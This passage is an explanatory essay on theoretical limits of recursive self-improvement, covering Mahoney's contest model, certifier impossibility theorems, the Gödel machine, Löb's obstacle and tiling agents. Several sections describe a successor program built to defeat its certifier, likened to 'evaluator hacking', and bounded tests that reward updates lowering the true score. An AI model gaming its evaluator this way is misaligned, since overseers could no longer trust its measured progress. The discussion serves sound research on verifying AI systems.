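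The RSA example shows that this is not always so, because multiplying two primes takes no skill at factoring. A shortcut doesn't always spoil the contest either. If only the child knows the shortcut, it wins because it is better at the puzzle. If both know it, the contest measures only how quickly they can apply it.

Mahoney's last version allowed puzzles that might be easy, such as finding x when A + x = B. He expected this version to fail because a randomly modified child is less intelligent than its parent on average, and the contest would let too many worse children win. Suppose that one child in 100 is better than its parent and wins 60 per cent of contests, while the other 99 are worse and win 40 per cent. For every 100 children, an average of about 40 worse ones and 0.6 better ones replace their parents, so intelligence declines over the generations.

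A longer contest reduces the effect of luck. If parent and child race on 131 separate puzzles and the child must win most of them to replace its parent, only about 1 per cent of worse children succeed, and about half of the replacements are improvements. With 501 puzzles, fewer than one worse child in 100,000 succeeds, and nearly every replacement is an improvement. Adding puzzles does not help if they measure the wrong skill.

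### Which problems are provably hard

Mahoney's most general objection was that "there are no provably hard problems." He wrote that people call a problem hard when many have tried and failed to solve it, so an agent that solves it has shown only that it is slightly more intelligent than those who failed.

The claim is false as it stands. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that programs with enough extra time can solve more problems. For example, a program can determine whether program x halts on input x within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of x, by running x for 2ⁿ steps. Suppose some program H could always determine this within n¹⁰ steps. We could then build a program G that runs H on x, then loops forever if H answers yes and stops if H answers no.

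Suppose G runs on its own text. If H outputs yes, G never halts, so H is wrong. If H outputs no, G halts after slightly more than n¹⁰ steps, which is fewer than 2ⁿ when n is large enough. We can make n as large as we like by adding lines to G that never run, so H is wrong in this case too. The same argument works for any other power of n, so this problem is provably hard.

It is no use for Mahoney's contest, however, because in general nobody knows a way to check the answer that is much quicker than running the program. He needed problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and nobody has proved that the candidates are hard. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which every correct "yes" has evidence that a program can check within such a bound. For subset-sum, the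 evidence is the numbers that add up to 0. If P equals NP, subset-sum and factoring are both easy to solve in this sense. Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) explains that researchers rely on assumptions such as P ≠ NP because they lack the tools to prove strong lower bounds without them.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that solving the NP problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. P versus NP remains open. The new algorithm would not help anyone win a puzzle race because, according to Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory.

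Mahoney was right to distrust failed attempts as evidence. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to 0, and researchers widely believed that no program could solve it in substantially fewer than n² steps. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a text written about two years earlier. The text gives the many failed attempts to find a faster program as one reason for this belief, with the caveat that they are not mathematical evidence. A new algorithm had disproved the belief by the time the post appeared.

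In 2009 Mahoney wrongly added that even if P ≠ NP, nobody would know which NP-complete problems are hard. If P ≠ NP, they are all hard. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates quickly into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. His point about easy examples is sounder. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that every fast program fails on some examples, and a contest needs a way to generate such examples.

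Without a proof that factoring is hard, nobody can guarantee that the contest will keep producing better agents, but it can still detect improvements. If factoring turns out to be easy, the first agent to discover the fast method will win its race, though later races may have little improvement left to reward.

### A successor that defeats its certifier

A contest like this tests one skill, and a poor measure can reward the wrong thing. When a member of the AGI list proposed measuring intelligence by output relative to resource use, Mahoney answered that a program printing "paperclip" forever would score well. So we have to distinguish the score people care about from the test a machine applies.

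In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, published in October 2026, Brian Moser and four colleagues build this distinction into a model. The true score of program p is J(p), which need not be computable. A certifier V takes a program p and a proposed successor q, always halts, and outputs 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. The successor is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A certifier is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

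The first theorem uses a very simple score. Let J(p) be 1 if program p halts on input 0 with output 1, and 0 otherwise. The theorem is that no certifier is both sound and complete for this score.

To prove it, suppose that V is such a certifier, and let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. For any text e, let f(e) be the text of a program that computes V(p, e) and then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects. A procedure can write f(e) without running V, by the s-m-n theorem. The recursion theorem then gives a program q that computes the same function as f(q). In effect, q does this:

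```
if V(p, my own text) = 1 then print 0 else print 1
```

V always halts, so q does too. There are two possibilities:

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. V has accepted a program that is no better than p, so it is not sound.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

V therefore cannot be both sound and complete. The candidate q is good if V rejects it and bad if V accepts it.

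The same proof works for any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. In chess, for example, q could run the certifier on itself, then play badly if the certifier accepts it and well if the certifier rejects it.

The argument for Mahoney's definition is slightly different, because running time also affects the scores. Let larger outputs be better, and let P output t + 1. Let Q run the certifier on the pair (P, Q), then output 0 if the certifier accepts and t + 2 if it rejects. The certifier's input does not depend on t, so it takes a fixed number of steps, and Q has time to finish whenever t is large enough. Q therefore beats P at every sufficiently large t if the certifier rejects the pair, and never beats P if the certifier accepts it. So no certifier can accept exactly the improvements in Mahoney's sense, at least under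 the condition reconstructed earlier.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem is close to Rice's theorem. For a fixed p, whether q is better than p depends only on the function q computes, so Rice's theorem already implies that no program can decide this in every case. They regard the explicit candidate q as an addition, but a well-known proof of Rice's theorem also uses the recursion theorem to construct the same kind of program. The results about search and time limits are more substantial additions. They also wrote formal versions of Theorems 1 to 3 in Lean, a proof checker.

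They see q as a formal counterpart of "evaluator hacking", in which a system learns to satisfy its test instead of the goal behind the test. The comparison fits only the case where q is accepted and turns out to be bad. A system that exploits its evaluator doesn't need to be good when rejected, but q is constructed that way so that the certifier is wrong in both cases.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the test

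Theorem 2 shows that no searcher can find an improvement in every list, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list. Finding just one improvement might seem easier than a certifier's task, which is to judge every program that anyone proposes.

Let S(p, e) be the output of a searcher that receives the current program p and the code e of a list generator. The searcher always halts and outputs either a program from the list or "none found". It is sound if any program it outputs is an improvement. It is weakly complete if it outputs some program whenever the list contains an improvement.

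Again let p be a program that outputs 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a generator e whose list begins with a program q and has p in every other position, where q does the following on input 0. It runs S(p, e), then outputs 0 if the searcher chose q and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses q, then q is no better than p, so the searcher is not sound. If it does not choose q, then q is the only improvement in the list, and the searcher has either chosen p, which is not an improvement on itself, or wrongly reported "none found".

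The list contains only two different programs, so the theorem can apply even when a search is restricted to a few candidates. For any particular list, some searcher gives the right answer, since a programmer could write that answer into the searcher. The theorem rules out a single searcher that works for every list.

Randomness does not help either. If a coin-tossing certifier erred on each pair with probability at most one third, a deterministic program could replace it by simulating every possible sequence of tosses, as described earlier. That program would be sound and complete, which is impossible.

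Keeping the certifier's code secret protects against proposers who would need that code to write q. The certifier still isn't sound and complete, because the program on which it fails exists whether or not anyone can find it. The secrecy may not last, since a proposer can learn to predict the certifier by observing what it accepts. For every memory state, a certifier with a memory also fails on some program.

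Moser and colleagues exempt a test that consults a person, on the grounds that it is not computable. But if some program could reproduce all the person's answers, the person and the machine together would act as an ordinary certifier, and the theorem would apply.

### Tests with a time limit

The theorems assume that programs may run for any length of time. But in Theorem 3, each program runs for at most T steps, and the searcher generates at most B proposals, spending at most T_E steps on each. The score J_T(p) is 1 if program p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher calculates J_T(p), then generates the proposals one by one, skips any that take more than T_E steps to generate, and runs each of the others for up to T steps. It outputs the first one with a higher score than p.

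If T is a million, B is 100 and T_E is 10,000, this takes at most about 102 million simulated steps. The searcher is sound for the bounded score, and it finds an improvement whenever the list contains one, provided every proposal is generated in time. The limits can depend on p and the generator, as long as a program can compute them before the search begins.

The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole search before producing any output. The search takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0, and not choosing it is correct.

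The self-reference argument would again apply to a certifier much faster than this. Let p score 0, and suppose a certifier could decide exactly, for every q, whether q outputs 1 within T steps, while always taking far fewer than T steps. Then a program q would have time to run the certifier on itself and do the opposite. A certifier that is exact for all programs with a budget of T steps must therefore sometimes take about T steps. Some of Mahoney's argument still holds if computing time replaces intelligence. A parent with a much smaller budget cannot judge every such successor exactly, although it can still check the factors that a successor finds.

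Moser and colleagues also cover agents that interact with an environment. If an agent has 20 turns and the environment gives one of two replies each time, there are about a million possible series of replies. A program can calculate the agent's expected reward exactly if every turn has a time limit and all probabilities and rewards are fractions that the program can compute. With arbitrary computable real numbers, exact comparison is impossible in general, as it was for Mahoney's goals, so a certifier can accept only successors whose lead is clearly larger than some fixed margin.

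A test that correctly compares bounded scores can still be wrong about true scores. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the bounded score and lowers the true score. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the starting program solves all of them, but always just after the time limit. Each update lets the program solve one more task within the limit but makes it give up on another.

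| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| p₁ | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| p₂ | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| p₃ | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| p₄ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| p₅ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A certifier that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all five updates. No program in the series refers to itself or is designed to deceive the certifier. A single update could do more damage. Switching to a program that solved one task within the time limit and never solved any other would raise the bounded score from 0 to 1 but lower the true score from 10 to 1.

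The true score can never fall below the bounded score in this model, because a task solved in time counts towards both. If the test sometimes accepted wrong answers, the true score could fall below the bounded one. Whether p₅ is worse than p₀ also depends on the user. The true score gives full credit for late answers, but someone who cannot wait would prefer p₅. For users who can wait, Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of these checks.

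### Certifiers that miss some improvements

The theorems rule out a certifier that is both sound and complete, but they don't rule out self-improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, since a certifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A process can keep improving with a sound certifier that misses many improvements, as long as the certifier accepts enough of them.

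For example, let p be a program that we know outputs 0, and let a certifier accept a successor to p only after seeing it output 1 within a million steps. This certifier never accepts a bad successor to p, but it can reject an improvement. Suppose the proposed successor is a program q that runs the certifier on q. The certifier reaches its time limit and rejects q, although q eventually outputs 1.

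Mahoney's sequence t + n has a sound certifier that never runs a program. It accepts Q as a successor to P only if P is the exact text of some program Pₙ in the sequence and Q is the same text with n + 1 in place of n. A single proof that every such step is an improvement justifies everything the certifier accepts. It accepts infinitely many improvements in a row but rejects the program that outputs t², which is better than all of them.

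A more flexible certifier, like the one in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, accepts a successor only with a proof that it is better. For the simple score of Theorem 1, such a certifier must miss infinitely many improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a program could list every pair (p, q) in which q is better than p, by trying all proofs for all pairs and adding the missing pairs. For a fixed q that outputs 1, the list would contain (p, q) exactly when p never outputs 1. We could then decide whether any given p outputs 1 by running p while generating the list, until either p outputs 1 or (p, q) appears. But by Rice's theorem, no program can decide this for every p.

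### Certifying general intelligence

Nine months before this work, Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reached a similar conclusion about certifying that an agent is generally intelligent. Majumdar defines generality relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a performance measure, and limits on resources such as time and memory. The main theorem on certification states that no program can take an agent's description and decide, correctly for every agent, whether it is general in this sense. It follows that no agent can run such a test on itself either. Majumdar concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they depend on an agent certifying its own generality or that of its successor.

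Majumdar's theorem is too broad as stated. Its proof relies on Rice's theorem, which does not cover questions with a time limit, and Majumdar's definition includes a time budget. Suppose the only tasks are two yes-or-no questions, and an agent counts as general if it answers both correctly within 1,000 steps. A program can then check whether an agent is general by running it. The definition also includes requirements such as adaptability, but a program could check these in the same way if the tasks, updates and resources were all finite and the probabilities were computable fractions. Theorem 3 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* works for the same reason.

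A version of it holds for infinitely many tasks if the time allowed increases from one task to the next. Suppose that on task n an agent runs some program e for n steps, then answers correctly if e has not halted and incorrectly if it has. The agent succeeds at every task exactly when e never halts, so no program can decide in general whether such an agent always succeeds. Even then, the conclusion about self-improvement does not follow if the process needs only a sound certifier or only compares a successor with its parent.

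Majumdar's point that generality depends on the choice of tasks applies to such comparisons. Suppose a parent solves 90 per cent of arithmetic problems and 50 per cent of chess problems, while its child solves 80 per cent and 70 per cent. If four in five problems are arithmetic, the parent solves 82 per cent overall and the child 78. If half are arithmetic, the parent solves 70 per cent and the child 75. Which program is better depends on the mix of problems, and neither program's text determines what that mix should be.

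Mahoney raised the same difficulty in September 2008 about a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The measure averages an agent's rewards over environments that random programs simulate. He objected that nobody knows which of these environments are useful. He wrote that if we knew, we would already be that intelligent, or would at least have a step-by-step process for becoming so.

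## The Gödel machine and the problem of trusting a successor's proofs

A rigorous model of self-improvement already existed when Mahoney asked for one in 2008. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. He presented a shorter version, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, at a conference in 2005, and a revision of the original report followed in 2006. The model is named after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula about its own unprovability. The Serious Science lecture text *Gödel Machine* calls the model, in a certain sense, a formal version of Good's 1965 remarks on an intelligence explosion.

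### What the model specifies

The machine has fixed hardware, such as a Turing machine or an abstract model of a personal computer, and a single life of T steps. Its state s(t) is a string of bits that records everything in the machine at step t. The environment has its own state, Env(t), and a fixed function F gives the machine's next state:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1)).

One part of the state holds the latest input and another the output, such as control signals for a robot. A third part, p, holds the software. At the start, p contains a proof searcher and a problem-solver, which can be any existing learning program. The software can overwrite itself but not the clock or the input.

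Some inputs are rewards. The usual goal is to maximise the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and E stands for the expected value. A designer can choose a different goal, such as the worst-case reward, if a formula can express it. Slow computation has a cost under this goal because it leaves less time to collect rewards.

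The software also contains the axioms from which the searcher builds its proofs. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the state;
- rewards and costs, for example that the total rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11;
- whatever the designer knows about how the environment responds to outputs, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions;
- the initial state, including the initial software;
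- the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings.

The initial software therefore contains a description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.

### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher tries short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can add an axiom to the current proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier lines, or delete a line to save memory. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a theorem, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. None of these operations can add an invalid line, so the proofs need no separate check.

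A proof technique also writes a candidate program, *switchprog*, which would rewrite p. The search succeeds when the proof ends in a target theorem of this form:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0).

If the switchbit is 1, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine keeps its present software and continues searching for other rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, a short routine confirms that enough time remains before t₁, sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts *switchprog*.

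Suppose a machine lives for 1,000,000 steps and earns a point for each puzzle it solves. The environment supplies at most one puzzle every 100 steps. The initial solver needs 100 steps per puzzle but gets only half the machine's time, so it earns a point every 200 steps. The searcher finds a solver that needs 50 steps per puzzle, so it would earn a point every 100 steps. Installing it takes 1,000 steps, and t₁ is step 210,000.

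| Choice at step 210,000 | Calculation | Points still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | (790,000 − 1,000) ÷ 100 | 7,890 |
| Keep searching | at most 10,000 ÷ 200 + 780,000 ÷ 100 | at most 7,850 |

The second row assumes the machine can prove from its own code that it could not complete any other rewrite within 10,000 steps. If it kept searching, it would earn 50 points in that time, and even a perfect replacement could earn only 7,800 afterwards. Waiting could therefore earn at most 7,850 points, which is less than switching now would earn, so the target theorem holds. If installation took 10,000 steps instead, switching would earn 7,800 points. It might still be the better choice, but this argument would no longer prove it.

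The proof is easy only because puzzles arrive slowly. If a better solver could earn a point every 10 steps, waiting might be worth as much as 78,050 points. The machine would then have to prove that its searcher won't find such a solver soon, which means predicting the results of its own search.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem applies to any utility function that a formula can express, provided the axioms are consistent. Every rewrite the machine carries out is then "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost directly from the target theorem, because the value of keeping the present software already includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore takes all of them into account.

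The value of switching depends on everything the new software will do, including how it later rewrites itself. The machine therefore can't adopt a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing, unless it proves that doing so is good by its present utility function. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine needs no separate levels for improving itself, improving how it improves itself, and so on.

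A Gödel machine's self-rewrites are globally optimal only relative to its utility function, axioms, present searcher and remaining time. A far better program may exist that the present searcher would not find within the machine's life. Switching to a mediocre program is then globally optimal, because waiting would bring nothing better.

Consistency is also too weak a condition if utility means the reward the machine actually receives. Suppose the machine has an axiom that a certain lever always gives 3 points, when it actually gives none. This axiom may be consistent with all the others, and the machine could use it to prove that it should pull the lever for its whole lifetime. The axioms must be true for the theorem to guarantee real rewards.

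If the machine has an axiom that the lever always produces a reward, its theorems contradict each other once it pulls the lever and records no reward. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could then prove that any rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid some of these problems. If the axiom gives the lever a 99 per cent chance of producing a reward, a single failure is consistent with it.

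### Mahoney's requirements

The Gödel machine meets several of the requirements that Mahoney set out in 2008, but not all of them.

| Requirement | The Gödel machine |
|---|---|
| The program rewrites its own code | It can rewrite all of its software, including the proof searcher |
| The parent alone judges its successor | The present software judges by proof, while the environment only supplies inputs and rewards |
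| The program knows its goal and how to compute it | The goal is among its axioms, but it only has to prove which of two utilities is higher |
| It can test for progress | It can, but it misses every improvement it cannot prove |
| It uses only information available at the start | This depends on the task |
| Each program produces a better one, without end | Nothing guarantees even one rewrite |
| Somebody can run a toy version | Nobody had built one by the end of 2013 |

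One of Schmidhuber's examples satisfies the condition on information. The machine has to prove or disprove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, receives a reward of 1/t if this takes t steps, and needs no other input. His example of a robot searching for fuel fails the condition because the robot learns about its surroundings as it goes.

A programmer chooses the Gödel machine's measure of success, as with the genetic algorithms that Mahoney excluded, but the machine's utility function is part of its software and the machine can reason about it. The designer also chooses the axioms, and the more useful theorems the designer adds to them, the less the machine has "figured out for itself". Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems should be added so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch.

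A Gödel machine's self-improvement also need not be recursive. A machine with a 100-year life might spend 10 years building faster hardware and then improve further. But if repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time, making this its only improvement. The model does, however, include a procedure by which a program establishes that its successor is better, which Mahoney's own definition lacks.

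### Unprovable improvements and expensive proofs

A Gödel machine makes only the improvements it can prove useful, and any system that requires such proofs must miss some improvements. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, connects this limit with Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem. For some environments and utility functions, the machine never proves a target theorem, so it runs its initial solver for its whole lifetime and wastes the time it spends searching for proofs.

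Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. This is unconvincing, because engineers constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved. He has a better answer to Rice's theorem. The theorem concerns programs with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life meets only a limited number of events. Questions about a finite, fully specified life have computable answers, but computing them may take longer than the life lasts.

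The time needed to find proofs is a more immediate problem. The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques much as Levin search divides time among programs. Suppose there are 64 possible instructions and a useful technique consists of ten of them. Its share of the time is 64⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻⁶⁰. If the technique takes 1,000 steps to run, the searcher may need about 10²¹ steps, which is more than 36,000 years at a billion steps a second. The machine could replace this searcher with a better one, but the original searcher would first have to find the replacement.

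Some useful rewrites have short proofs. If the environment rewards the machine for pressing a lever, but the initial solver makes enormous preparations before it acts, it may be simple to prove that the machine should abandon the preparations and press the lever. Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, since the proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

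Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubted that anyone could build a practical Gödel machine. Schmidhuber was a co-author, as was Bas Steunebrink, with whom he had suggested steps towards an implementation in 2012. They reported that none yet existed. In their view, nobody had explained how to design an initial solver and a utility function general enough for realistic tasks. Either the searcher would need very powerful axioms, which would require great foresight from its programmer, or its search would probably take too much computation. They added that the model is too abstract to indicate which parts of a system to rewrite.

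The objection about search has weakened since then, because computers have become much better at finding formal proofs. In 2026, for example, Fortnow noted a computer-generated formal proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. But better provers do not supply true axioms about the environment, and a prover strong enough to find the proofs would already be a very capable program.

Nivel and colleagues built a system that judges changes by experience. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the system adds small models of what might have caused this. New models start with low reliability, so they have little influence until evidence supports them, and the system removes those that perform badly. After watching about 20 hours of interviews between people about recycling, which used a vocabulary of 100 words, the prototype could play either interviewer or interviewee without errors.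 The system keeps the best models it has, without proof that they are the best possible, and a misleading environment can make its changes useless. The designers also did not let it rewrite how it manages its motivations. The prototype learned from outside information, so it is not an example of what Mahoney wanted. The designers had not yet shown that the method works on a larger scale.

### Löb's theorem

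Schmidhuber's example of a faster searcher raises a problem of principle. Unless the time saved goes to the solver, a faster searcher is useful only because of the rewrites it will find later. To prove that the change is worthwhile, the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good. It can show that each will come with a proof, so it needs to infer "this rewrite is good" from "the searcher will have proved that this rewrite is good".

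Löb's theorem restricts this step. Let T be a formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in its language. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let T* be T with the extra axiom "φ is false". T* then proves that T does not prove φ. T* also proves that if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T causes no contradiction. T* therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. Since T* is inconsistent, T proves φ.

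A theory can therefore prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. If it could prove that conditional for every φ, it would prove that 0 = 1.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to agents that build other agents. Suppose agent A acts only when T proves that the action is safe. It considers building B, which is faster but follows the same rule with the same theory. A might reason as follows:

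1. If B carries out an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does is safe.

A can verify the first line by reading B's code. But by Löb's theorem, A can prove the second line for a particular action only if T already proves that action safe. A would have to approve each of B's possible actions in advance, which would remove much of the reason for building B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the argument to work even when A cannot predict what B will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call this requirement the Vingean Principle in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

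The argument does work if B uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Each agent may be faster than its parent, but it can prove less. In the line of theorem-proving machines described earlier, each successor instead gains an axiom, because those machines do not require a proof that the new axiom is true.

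Löb's theorem concerns proofs of unlimited length. With a fixed limit on length, T can prove each statement of the form "if T proves φ within the limit, then φ" by examining every proof up to that limit. If one of them proves φ, then T has proved φ. If none does, the condition is false and the statement holds trivially. For a machine with a known, finite life, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation, since examining all these proofs takes at least as much work as the successor's own search.

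### Proposed ways out

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent that simply trusts its successors can also put off an important task forever. They call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will act only if it can prove that somebody will press the button, and that whatever Tuesday's version proves is true. It concludes that it can safely wait. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button, even though every version has a proof that somebody will.

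Fallenstein and Soares called the wider problem Vingean reflection. They regarded an agent's ability to reason reliably about its future versions as one condition for an intelligence explosion that serves human interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety, announced their separate paper on the problem in *New report* (2015).

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. One of them, parametric polymorphism, keeps the countdown from T₁₀ to T₀ but leaves the starting number unspecified, so parent and successor can use the same theory. The post leaves further questions open, including whether an agent can trust its own reasoning when it encounters that reasoning as an ordinary part of the world, for example as a proof left in its memory.

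Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, carried out part of this programme in HOL4, software for writing and checking formal proofs. They implemented the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" by constructing, inside HOL's logic, a model in which everything HOL proves is true, and showed how to ensure that φ has the same meaning inside and outside the model. This does not violate Löb's theorem, because the construction takes place in a stronger theory than the one whose proofs it justifies. The stronger theory assumes the existence of a large cardinal, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The guarantee depends on this assumption, and extending the method to a technique called model polymorphism requires a stronger one, an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals.

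Another approach is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would keep their properties. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. Demski and colleagues sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility under updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

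Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its action for every possible situation in a single calculation. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits and then act as the altered robot would have acted. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance does not have to trust a later version of itself.

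A further theorem covers agents that choose each action when the situation arises. Suppose an agent can either rewire itself today to take route A tomorrow, which it values at 10 points, or leave itself free to take whichever route seems best tomorrow. It has a reason to rewire itself only if it expects that free choice to be worth less than 10 points. The theorem assumes that an agent never undervalues its later choices in this way, even though it doesn't know what they will be. Demski and colleagues concede that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also assume that each self-modification changes the agent's action in only one situation.

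*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of working notes, loosens the assumption about later choices. If the agent undervalues its later choices by at most ε points, no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. In the example, ε is 1, and rewiring looks better by exactly 1 point. The agent will end up trusting itself completely only if ε falls to zero as it learns, for all its possible self-modifications together.

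These theorems show when an agent would leave itself unchanged, not whether it can improve. They also assume that utility depends only on the agent's actions, not on how it computes them. A rewrite that produced the same actions with less computation would therefore add no utility, even though running faster is one of the clearest ways a program can improve.

### Measured performance in place of proof

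The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 avoids these difficulties by replacing proof with scores on programming tasks. It needs no axioms about its environment, and it can keep a change that nobody could prove is an improvement. But it loses the Gödel machine's guarantees that each change is better than continuing to search and that the change will be good for later rewrites. Losing the second guarantee matters in practice because Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between an agent's test results and its potential for further self-improvement.

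The guarantee depended on the axioms being true. A Gödel machine with a false axiom may delete the software it would need to recover from its mistake. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier agents in an archive, so it can return to them after a bad change.
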